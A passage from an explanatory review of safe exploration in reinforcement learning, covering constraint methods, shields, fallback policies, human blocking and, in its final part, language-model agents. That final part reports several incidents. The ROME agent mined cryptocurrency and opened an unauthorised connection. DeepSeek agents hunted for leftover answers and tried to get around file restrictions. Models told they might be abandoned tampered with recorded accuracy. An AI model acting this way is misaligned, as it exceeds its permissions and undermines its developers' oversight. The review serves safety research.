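Faster learning often came with more violations. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods on all but one task. The multiplier designed by Stooke and colleagues reduced violations on every task where either Lagrangian method had any, but slowed learning slightly on average. The trade-off was not strict, since FOCOPS learned fastest on three tasks, though it hardly learned on three others.

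Poor tuning also caused some of the drop in reward that seemed to come from enforcing safety. On a task where the robot pushes a block, making each policy update smaller raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, while the final cost stayed close to 25.

Tomilin and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn freely first and be made safe afterwards. On the hardest level of four tasks, they trained agents without a cost limit for the first half of training and with one for the second. This helped on a walking task, but on a robot-arm task every method except FOCOPS finished above the limit, which suggests that some unsafe behaviour is hard to undo.

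### Underestimating danger

Part of the problem may be that agents underestimate the danger of some actions. Most of these methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much cost will follow from an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that these estimates are too low because the agent looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost.

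Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The errors average zero for each action on its own. But the lower of the two estimates is 8 three-quarters of the time and 12 only when both are too high, so it averages 9. In general, with errors $\varepsilon_a$ that average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_C(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\Big]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

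where $Q_C$ is the true future cost. The critic then uses low estimates for later situations to calculate estimates for earlier ones, so the error spreads. Gao and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the real average cost over 1,000 episodes, for both CPO and the Stooke method, and found that they were consistently too low.

Their remedy, called MICE, keeps a memory of situations in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent gets into a similar situation, MICE adds an extra cost $c^I$, which is larger the more the situation resembles those in memory. The critic then learns from

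$$c+\beta\,c^I+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The weight $\beta$ goes up when the critic's estimates are below the costs measured in practice and down when they are above them.

In tests on eight simulated tasks, MICE substantially reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the comparison methods, or more. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed below 25 throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so the benefit did not come from general caution. A simpler correction, taking the higher of two critics' estimates, removed only part of the bias.

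These results are good evidence that underestimation contributes to violations, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the underestimation. The memory also steers the agent away from situations where it has already done harm, which could help even if the critic's estimates were accurate. The agent must do some harm before its own experience can supply these situations. For fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples would cost too much, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

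The proof that the estimates eventually become correct assumes that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, including stepping off the cliff.

### A safe result and a safe process

If training produces the policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, a safe final policy has to meet only one condition, while safe learning has to meet one for every policy the agent uses:

$$J_C(\pi_K)\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_C(\pi_k)\le d\;\text{ for every }k=0,\dots,K$$

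Cost limits are fairly good at producing the first kind of safety. Across all tasks and levels in CRAX, the ordinary Lagrangian method finished within the limit 96% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed penalty. This kind of safety may be enough for a developer if the agent learns in a simulator, where ruining sockets does no harm, and the simulator is accurate enough for the final policy to remain safe outside it.

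An agent that learns in a real building needs to stay within its cost limit while it is learning, and none of these methods reliably ensures that. Even an agent that stays within the limit may cause some harm in every episode. The sensible limit for putting a wet mop in a socket is zero, and an agent that learns only from its own accidents can't meet it. Methods meant to prevent every violation therefore have to give the agent some knowledge of the danger before it starts.

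## Can an agent be kept safe throughout its learning?

An agent can be certain to avoid serious accidents while it learns only if it starts with some knowledge of the danger. Suppose the cleaning robot finds identical unmarked switches in two buildings. One turns on a light, and the other sets off the sprinklers. If the robot cannot tell which building it is in, it will treat both switches the same way. To be certain of never setting off the sprinklers, it must never press either switch, so it never learns to turn on the light.

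*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls safe exploration "almost impossible" in a completely unknown environment for the same reason. Developers can supply the missing knowledge through a model of the dangers, a safe place to start, a cautious policy, or a person who recognises dangerous actions.

### A model of the dangers

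A shield, or safety filter, is a program that sits between an agent and its motors. It makes the same check at every step:

1. Take the action that the agent proposes.
2. Use a model to predict the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in the safe set, carry out the action.
4. If not, replace the action with one that keeps the agent in the safe set, usually the one closest to the proposal.

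The safe set should contain only states from which the agent can go on avoiding harm indefinitely, so it has to exclude some states in which no accident has happened yet. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for a glass door 1.5 metres away, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

A control barrier function makes this check gradual. It is a function $b(s)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter then solves

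$$\min_a\|a-a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,b(s_t)$$

where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. If $b$ is the distance to a wall and $\kappa=0.2$, a robot 1 metre away may move at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step and 16 in the one after, so it never reaches the wall. For a robot that can't stop at once, $b$ also has to depend on speed.

This protection depends on how accurate the model is. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, but a shield designed for dry floors lets it keep going until it is 2 metres from the door. Designers can add a margin for such errors, but Yang and colleagues point out that hand-written constraints are usually already so strict that they leave the agent an unreasonably small area to work in.

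Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make a filter called ATACOM less restrictive without making it less safe. ATACOM uses a robot's equations of motion to keep every constraint $k_i(s)$ at or below zero. Near a constraint's boundary, it weakens movement both towards and away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving.

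Their version, ATACOM-DC, first compensates for any drift that would carry the robot over the boundary. It then calculates how the proposed action $u$ would change each constraint:

$$\dot k_i=J_i(s)\,G(s)\,u$$

Here $G$ describes how the action changes the robot's state, and $J_i$ describes how the state changes the constraint. A positive result means the robot would move towards the boundary, so the filter weakens the action. The filter ignores constraints with a negative result for that step.

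One test of ATACOM-DC used simulated air hockey, in which a robot arm had to hit a puck into a goal without exceeding its joint limits, leaving the table area or letting its links drop too low. Over 15 runs, the arm learned faster with ATACOM-DC than with ATACOM, hit the puck harder and scored more often. An ordinary agent with no filter could not learn the task, so the constraints helped the arm learn as well as protecting it.

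The violations were close to zero, but not zero. Magliano and colleagues attribute them to the model, which leaves out the arm's torques and low-level controller. These omissions matter more when the arm moves fast, and the new filter allowed faster movement. The safety guarantee requires a perfect model and perfect constraints, which the experiment did not have even in simulation.

### A safe place to start

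Some methods need much less than a full model of the dangers. The agent starts in a small area known to be safe, measures how safe it is, and expands outward. This works if safety changes gradually from place to place, as when a slope gets steeper little by little.

Many of these methods use a Gaussian process, which estimates a function from a limited number of measurements. For every point $s$ it gives an estimate $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$, which is small near the measurements and larger further away. If a higher score means a safer place and $h$ is the lowest acceptable score, a simple rule is to visit only points where

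$$\mu(s)-2\sigma(s)>h$$

Suppose a point has an estimate of 1.0 and the threshold is 0.5. If the uncertainty is 0.2, the estimate minus twice the uncertainty is 0.6, so the agent may go there. If the uncertainty is 0.3, the result is 0.4, so the agent has to stay away, even though the estimate is the same. It can measure nearby safe points first and check this one again once the uncertainty has fallen.

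If the errors follow a bell curve, a point that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. An agent that visits hundreds of such points would probably misjudge some of them, so methods with safety proofs use a margin wide enough to cover all the checks together.

An agent can get stuck at a point that is itself safe. For example, a rover that drives down to the flat floor of a crater may be unable to climb out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain that SafeOpt, an early Gaussian-process method, can try any input it has certified as safe, in any order. An agent that has to travel also needs a safe path to each new place and a safe path back.

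Gaussian processes also get slow, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much work. Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes a constant amount of work to update. Their method certifies a new place $s$ from a known one $s'$ if

$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge h$$

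where $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible score at the known place and $L$ is the fastest the score can change with distance. If $l(s')$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and the score changes by at most 0.2 per metre, everything within 2 metres is safe. The agent then checks that it can get there and back.

In tests that included real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, in far less time and with no violations. But the agent was given $L$ and the exact destination of each move. A real rover's wheels can slip, and a hole hidden under sand would break the assumption that safety changes gradually.

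### How far the safe region can grow

When an agent's model of what its actions will do is uncertain, only a small region is definitely safe, and exploring that region yields little data for improving the model. Yang and colleagues worked out where the cycle of improving the model and expanding the safe region stops.

The model $\hat f(x,u)$ gives the set of states that could follow from taking action $u$ in state $x$. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the safety constraint and every state that could follow is also in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone is therefore safe whichever of the possible states follows.

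The agent explores the whole zone, so it learns exactly what happens there. To expand the zone, it has to become more certain about what happens outside, where it has no data. Yang and colleagues proved that this requires some assumption of continuity. Suppose a push moves a cart from position 8 to position 10, and starting one unit away can change the result by at most 2. The same push from position 9 must then leave the cart between 8 and 12. If the model's earlier prediction ranged from 5 to 15, the agent can rule out more than half of that range without trying the push.

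The zone grows, the model improves, and this repeats until neither can improve further. The final zone may be much smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model could use safely. The table shows what share of that larger zone the method found in three simulated tasks.

| Task | Setting | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding block | Standard | 100% |
| Sliding block | Exact model at only one point at the start | 0.04% |
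| Sliding block | Limit on change set to 1.90 (true value 1.73) | 100% |
| Sliding block | Limit on change set to 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Pendulum | Standard | 52% |
| Steered vehicle with an obstacle | Standard | 96% |

There were no safety violations, but the method was very sensitive to the information the agent started with. On the sliding block, overestimating the limit on change by 10% did not harm the final result, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. Underestimating it is worse, because the agent could then wrongly certify a dangerous action as safe. Some of the shortfall on the pendulum may come from the approximation the algorithm uses because an exact calculation would take far too long. The algorithm also has to go through every state and action, which is practical only for small problems.

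### A cautious policy to fall back on

Developers often have a policy that is safe but not very good, such as a slow driving program. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent depart from a policy like this only while it can still afford to return to it. Their method, SOOPER, allows the agent's own action $a_t$ if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ is the limit for the episode, and $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and we ignore the discount $\gamma$. The agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but if the estimate is 7, the cautious policy takes over.

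The agent can still try dangerous actions inside a learned model of the world, where they do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent gets only the reward that policy is expected to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can safely earn more by itself. As it gathers real data, the uncertainty penalty in $Q$ shrinks, so the agent can act for itself more often.

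Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly at a known maximum rate, and that the truth always lies within the model's range of uncertainty. In practice, they estimated that uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Networks can agree on a wrong prediction for inputs they have never seen, so the third assumption may fail in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs it to hold.

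In tests on five simulated tasks, SOOPER used cautious policies trained under somewhat different physics. It stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five, and did at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within it. It also worked with camera images on a pole swing-up task, and with a cautious policy learned entirely from recorded data.

### What a guarantee of zero violation covers

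*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a guarantee of zero constraint violation for agents that must balance several goals, such as speed and energy use. The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. In the basic version, the agent also knows that policy's expected cost.

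Before each episode, the algorithm works out a promising new policy and an upper bound $U$ on its expected cost. If $U$ is above the limit $\tau$, it runs the known safe policy, with cost $\gamma_0$, with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-\tau}{U-\gamma_0}$$

and the new policy otherwise. With a limit of 10, a safe policy that costs 4 and a bound of 16, $\psi$ is one half. The expected cost is then at most $0.5\times4+0.5\times16=10$, which meets the limit.

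But the agent chooses one policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. In this example, half of the episodes use a policy that could cost 16 on average, and this still counts as zero violation under the guarantee. In the first episode, if the highest possible cost is 20, the algorithm may act completely at random with a probability of 37.5%, because the expected cost would be 10 even if the random actions led to the highest cost.

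That may be acceptable if the cost is battery power or wear on a motor. It doesn't help with the wet mop and the electrical socket, where the limit should be zero. The theorem requires the known policy's cost to be below the limit, and costs can't be negative, so the limit can't be zero. Wendl and colleagues' proof also rules out a limit of zero, because it requires the best safe policy to cost strictly less than the limit.

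Li and colleagues also considered an agent that knows only that some safe policy exists and has to search for one. The total violation during the search is bounded by a constant, however long training lasts, but the bound on the length of the search grows with the fourth power of the episode's length and the square of the number of states. The work is purely theoretical, so no experiments show how much harm the search would do in practice.

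### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can often recognise danger that they could not write down as a formula. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for proposing the bad action. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

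Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where they had to avoid shooting their own barriers.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to die on the first level. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not stop. The agent could die in many different ways, and it found situations that the blocking network misclassified. The network faced distributional shift, because the agent's behaviour changed as it learned, and something close to an adversary, because the agent could benefit from the network's mistakes.

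Penalties without blocking did not make the agents safe either. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid the forbidden area, but then it had few recent examples of the penalty and gradually forgot it. It had to enter the area again to relearn the penalty. A permanent blocker prevents this, and the one trained for Pong even stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Saunders and colleagues did not expect their version to scale, and estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time. They also slowed the games down so that a person could react, and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. A person who intervened when the robot was 1.5 metres from the glass door would be too late.

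### Simulators, recovery and resets

An agent can also make its mistakes in a simulator, if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough. That is hardest to achieve for tasks that involve people, which Saunders and colleagues consider the most safety-critical. But a simulator that is too inaccurate to produce the final policy may still be good enough to train the cautious policy that SOOPER starts from.

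A recovery policy takes over when an agent gets close to danger and steers it back to safety. Yang and colleagues describe Recovery RL, which uses existing data to learn which situations the agent can still recover from, and switches policies based on that. Its reliability depends on how well the data cover dangerous situations, and such data are often scarce because people try to avoid those situations.

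Most experiments also rely on resets. When an episode ends, somebody puts the robot back at the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could have got back by itself. An agent can learn a second policy for returning to the start, and abandon an attempt when a return begins to look unlikely. But if it has to learn from its own experience which situations it can't return from, it will get stuck in some of them first. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

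### Tests on real machines

The clearest test of safety during learning on a real machine is SOOPER's remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. It started with a cautious policy from a simulator and learned to earn about twice as much reward, while its average penalty for unsafe behaviour stayed within the limit throughout. But with only five training runs, the true share of runs that would break the limit could be as high as 45%, even if none of the five did.

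Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC only in simulation. They report that researchers had already used the original ATACOM to fine-tune an existing policy on a real air hockey robot, but they leave learning from scratch on a real robot to future work.

Other experiments on real robots have aimed to reduce the work people have to do. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learning system decides when to let the arm's policy act and when to help, either by steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration or by running a programmed sequence of movements. It regularly withholds help for a while to test whether the policy can now manage alone.

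| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (a person makes the corrections) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

This saves a lot of labour and makes Saunders and colleagues' worry about years of human time less serious for tasks like these. But the intervention rate measures how much people had to help, not how much danger the arm was in. The automated help can fail when the system misjudges an object's position, and Lin and colleagues kept a human override for safety, so somebody still has to be ready to stop the arm.

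## How do language model agents explore unsafely?

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do damage with a single command, for example by deleting a folder, installing a program or sending a file to a stranger. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for this kind of work, so the models have to try commands before they have learned which ones are useful.

### Learning by running commands

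Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the system in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. Training repeats these steps:

1. Give the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment with the files and software the task needs.
2. Run each command the model writes, and show it the output so that it can choose the next one.
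3. When the model finishes, score the result, for example by the share of tests that the repaired program passes.
4. Adjust the model's weights to make the commands in high-scoring attempts more likely.

A language model agent explores by choosing its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task differ. If it has a command line, it can type anything, which gives it far more possible actions than the handful of moves available to an agent in a gridworld.

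In its simplest form, step 4 changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the record of one attempt and $R(\tau)$ is its score. If a harmful command makes no difference to the score, this update on average makes the command neither more nor less likely. Training therefore doesn't discourage the harm unless somebody detects it and adds a cost.

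Rare events also matter more at this scale. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. If one attempt in a million included a dangerous command, there would be about three such attempts a day.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba-linked team trained ROME, an agent that writes software and uses tools. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs.

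The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been told to do either of these things and did not need to do them to complete its tasks. The problem had not been visible in the team's training curves.

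In response, the team collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built new training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding task that tempts the agent to change protected system files. It paired these tasks with safe solutions for the agent to learn from. Axios reports in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that the team also tightened its restrictions on the model.

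The team does not say how many episodes were involved, how much the agent mined or where the money would have gone. It also does not explain how the traffic got past sandbox software that is supposed to limit network access, or whether the behaviour stopped after the new training. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check whether something the agent read had suggested mining. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond when Axios asked for comment in March 2026.

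### Was it exploration or a faulty objective?

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a way for the agent to earn more reward. The team's account contains no evidence for this. It does not compare rewards between episodes with and without mining, and it notes that mining diverted computing power from training.

If episodes with mining had scored higher, and mining had become more common during training, the objective would have been at fault, as in the boat race. The irregular timing of the alerts is weak evidence against that. It fits better with an agent that occasionally tried harmful commands that didn't affect its score.

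ROME's behavior was therefore probably unsafe exploration, made worse by sandboxes that did not contain the agent. As in island navigation, the objective was arguably incomplete too, since the developers did not want their hardware misused and the score apparently did not account for misuse.

DeepSeek's incidents are easier to classify. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched their sandboxes for leftover answers and looked outside them for existing code that did what the task required. DeepSeek restricted access to some of the files, and one agent tried to get around the restriction, which corrupted the file system's internal records and forced it to shut down. The objective contributed to this failure, because a score based on the final answer can reward finding the answer as much as working it out. But the shutdown was a side effect of the agent trying something without knowing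 what would happen, so the incident involved both a faulty objective and unsafe exploration.

Other agents did damage through ordinary mistakes. One searched every file on its machine and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. Another, during a security exercise, ran attack commands in its own environment instead of on the practice target and caused a similar crash. A third kept producing output until it had filled tens of gigabytes of storage. These are clear cases of unsafe exploration, since the agents gained nothing from the damage.

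DeepSeek gives no count of these incidents, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Risks from background information

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, tried to provoke harmful behaviour during training. They trained eight small open models on ordinary programming problems and ran the code the models wrote. They also added one of 108 background messages. A typical message told the model that a file recorded its accuracy and that its developers might abandon it if it did badly. Automatic checks then tested for harmful actions in the code, such as changing the recorded accuracy, deleting another model or using up the computer's memory.

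A third of the messages directly told the model to do something harmful, a third hinted at it and a third gave only background. In another test, two models worked as agents and found the same messages in a file next to the programming problem. The table shows the share of training runs with at least one harmful action for four of the models.

| Model | Direct instruction | Hint | Background only | Background only, in a file |
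|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 85.6% | 74.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 48.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 69.2% |

The 74.4% is by far the highest rate for background alone; the other seven models ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. This figure is a share of training runs, not of answers. If each run produced 1,000 answers and each answer independently had a 0.14% chance of being harmful, about 75% of runs would include at least one harmful answer.

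The reasoning models mostly ignored the message when it came with their instructions, but often acted on it when they found it in a file. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their surroundings. The file's name also marked it as important, which may have drawn the agents' attention.

In one test, researchers tracked the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B during training. When the reward depended only on solving the programming problem, the share fell quickly because the model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, which scored badly. The share didn't reach zero, and a more capable model could solve the problem and include the harmful code as well. Harmful answers became more common when the researchers added a reward for following instructions, which is less surprising given that the instructions in this test explicitly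 called for the harmful action.

Zhang and colleagues caution that these risks usually arise only under special conditions, such as particular background knowledge or a carefully built environment. They expect such behaviour to be only sporadic in current practice. The study is therefore good evidence that background information can lead a model to do harm during training, but its percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in ordinary training.

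### Isolated copies and saved states

Developers usually start by giving each agent an isolated copy of the system it works on. If the agent deletes a database in the copy, the real database is unaffected. The copy can run in a container or a virtual machine. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, so if one agent crashes that core, other agents' attempts can end too. DeepSeek can run up to 3,200 containers on one machine. Virtual machines each have their own operating system, which protects better, but they use more memory and start more slowly.

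Agents often need some access outside their sandbox, for example to download software, so DeepSeek gives each sandbox a list of permitted destinations and blocks all others. It also restricts which files an agent can open, even if the agent has full administrator rights inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, and did not measure how much the controls helped.

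Saved states make it possible to undo damage inside the sandbox. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system with three operations. A snapshot saves the agent's files and running programs, a rollback returns to an earlier snapshot, and a fork starts several separate attempts from the same one. Each snapshot stores only what has changed, so saving adds little overhead. On administration tasks, the system added 1–3% to completion time.

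Remote services are harder to restore because the agent's developers don't control them. Suppose an agent corrects some records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the developers restore only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain. Guo and colleagues therefore save the original records before each change, so that a later command can restore them. After a rollback, their system also identifies the current state for the agent, since its message history may describe changes that the rollback undid.

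Rollback can make exploration more productive as well as safer. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as much as one that could not. But rollback could not have fully undone the ROME incident. It could have restored changed files, but not recovered the computing time used for mining or any information already sent through the outside connection.

### Asking a person about what cannot be undone

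Developers can have a person approve the actions that would be hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. Actions that only read information are R0. An action is R1 if the agent can restore the previous state exactly, which requires three things:

- a complete record of the previous state
- permission to restore it without anyone else's help
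- no outsider who has already seen the change or acted on it

R2 covers actions that the agent can reverse except for a small, acceptable difference. By default, a tool that can destroy data within a closed system is R3. Sending content to outsiders is R4, because readers can remember a message after it is deleted. Any action the software doesn't recognise is also R4. The software refers R2, R3 and R4 actions to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to the system's existing rules.

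These classes can be hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI help. His ratings matched only 75 of 148 labels, and 67 of the 73 ratings that differed were more cautious than the original labels. Undoing an action can also cause new harm. In one test, restoring a file to an earlier version erased changes that someone else had made since.

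To estimate how well the method would work, they applied it to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In all 29 attacks where they could identify the relevant action, the method would have asked for approval of it. A simpler rule that asked before any change caught 18. The method caught the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused approval.

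On 1,209 runs without an attack, the method would have triggered 1,904 requests for human approval, or about 1.6 per run. That rate may be acceptable for an office assistant, but with 3 million training attempts a day it would produce about 4.7 million requests. Human approval is therefore more practical for agents in use than for agents in large-scale training, where developers have to rely mainly on isolation and automatic blocking.

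### Predicting the outcome or trying it first

A predictive guardrail is meant to catch dangerous actions automatically. Like the shields that protect robots, it predicts what an action will lead to before the agent takes it, but it uses a language model to do so. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction but didn't have to follow it. In a stricter version, the guardrail checked each action and sent risky ones back for revision.

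The table gives scores out of 100 on the office tasks for one of the four models, Qwen3.5-27B. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information.

| Check before an action | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional prediction | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Required prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Required check with irrelevant feedback | 88.6 | 71.9 |
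| Required check with reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Requiring predictions made all four models safer on the office tasks, but they had to process about six times as much text. On the household tasks, the requirement clearly increased the share of tasks completed safely for one model and reduced it for the other three, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

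Part of the problem is that the predictions often missed real risks, especially those more than one action ahead. High accuracy can hide these misses. If 95 of 100 actions are harmless, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five harmful ones.

The agents also didn't always rely on the content of the predictions. Irrelevant feedback produced a higher safety score than real predictions, so some of the benefit may come simply from interrupting the agent and making it reconsider. Reversed predictions produced the highest safety score, but agents that received them completed almost none of their work and so had few chances to break a rule.

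Zhao and colleagues then replaced the prediction with a trial run, in which they carried out the proposed action in a separate sandbox and checked what it did. For Qwen3.5-27B, this was much safer than no check, but no safer than prediction, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Knowing the true result of one action was not enough, because an action could be harmless on its own and still lead to a violation later. For example, reading a confidential file breaks no rule if the agent has permission, but including its contents in a later email might.

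### Learning rules from a single warning

An agent might also work out for itself what is dangerous. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (April 2026), Víctor Gallego tested this on five of the gridworlds. A language model played three episodes and received one bit per step, indicating whether the step had been dangerous but not why. The model then wrote a short list of rules, which it used in the next three episodes. It repeated this for three rounds, with no change to its weights.

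With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five environments. People can read and correct the resulting rules, such as one to treat the whisky as a wall. Models that reflected on reward alone did worse in several environments. In the boat race, Claude began with the right behaviour but usually abandoned it after reflecting.

These results offer little evidence about robustness. Four of the five environments test specification problems. Only whisky and gold belongs to the robustness group defined by Leike and colleagues, and in that one the agents needed only the reward, not the danger signal. The experiment left out the environments for distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration.

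The method also needs some dangerous actions to learn from. In the one set of Claude runs that Gallego reports round by round, the agent triggered two or three first-round warnings in four of the five environments. That is far fewer accidents than the 2017 agents had on island navigation, though the tasks were different. Even two or three would be too many if a single mistake could shut down a file system.

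A person or program must also detect the danger. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, average performance fell by only 15%, though it fell by 59% in one environment. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse. The firewall alerts in the ROME incident were roughly this kind of signal, since they showed when something had gone wrong but not which command had caused it. If the firewall had not flagged the traffic, the agent's developers would have had no warning to learn from.
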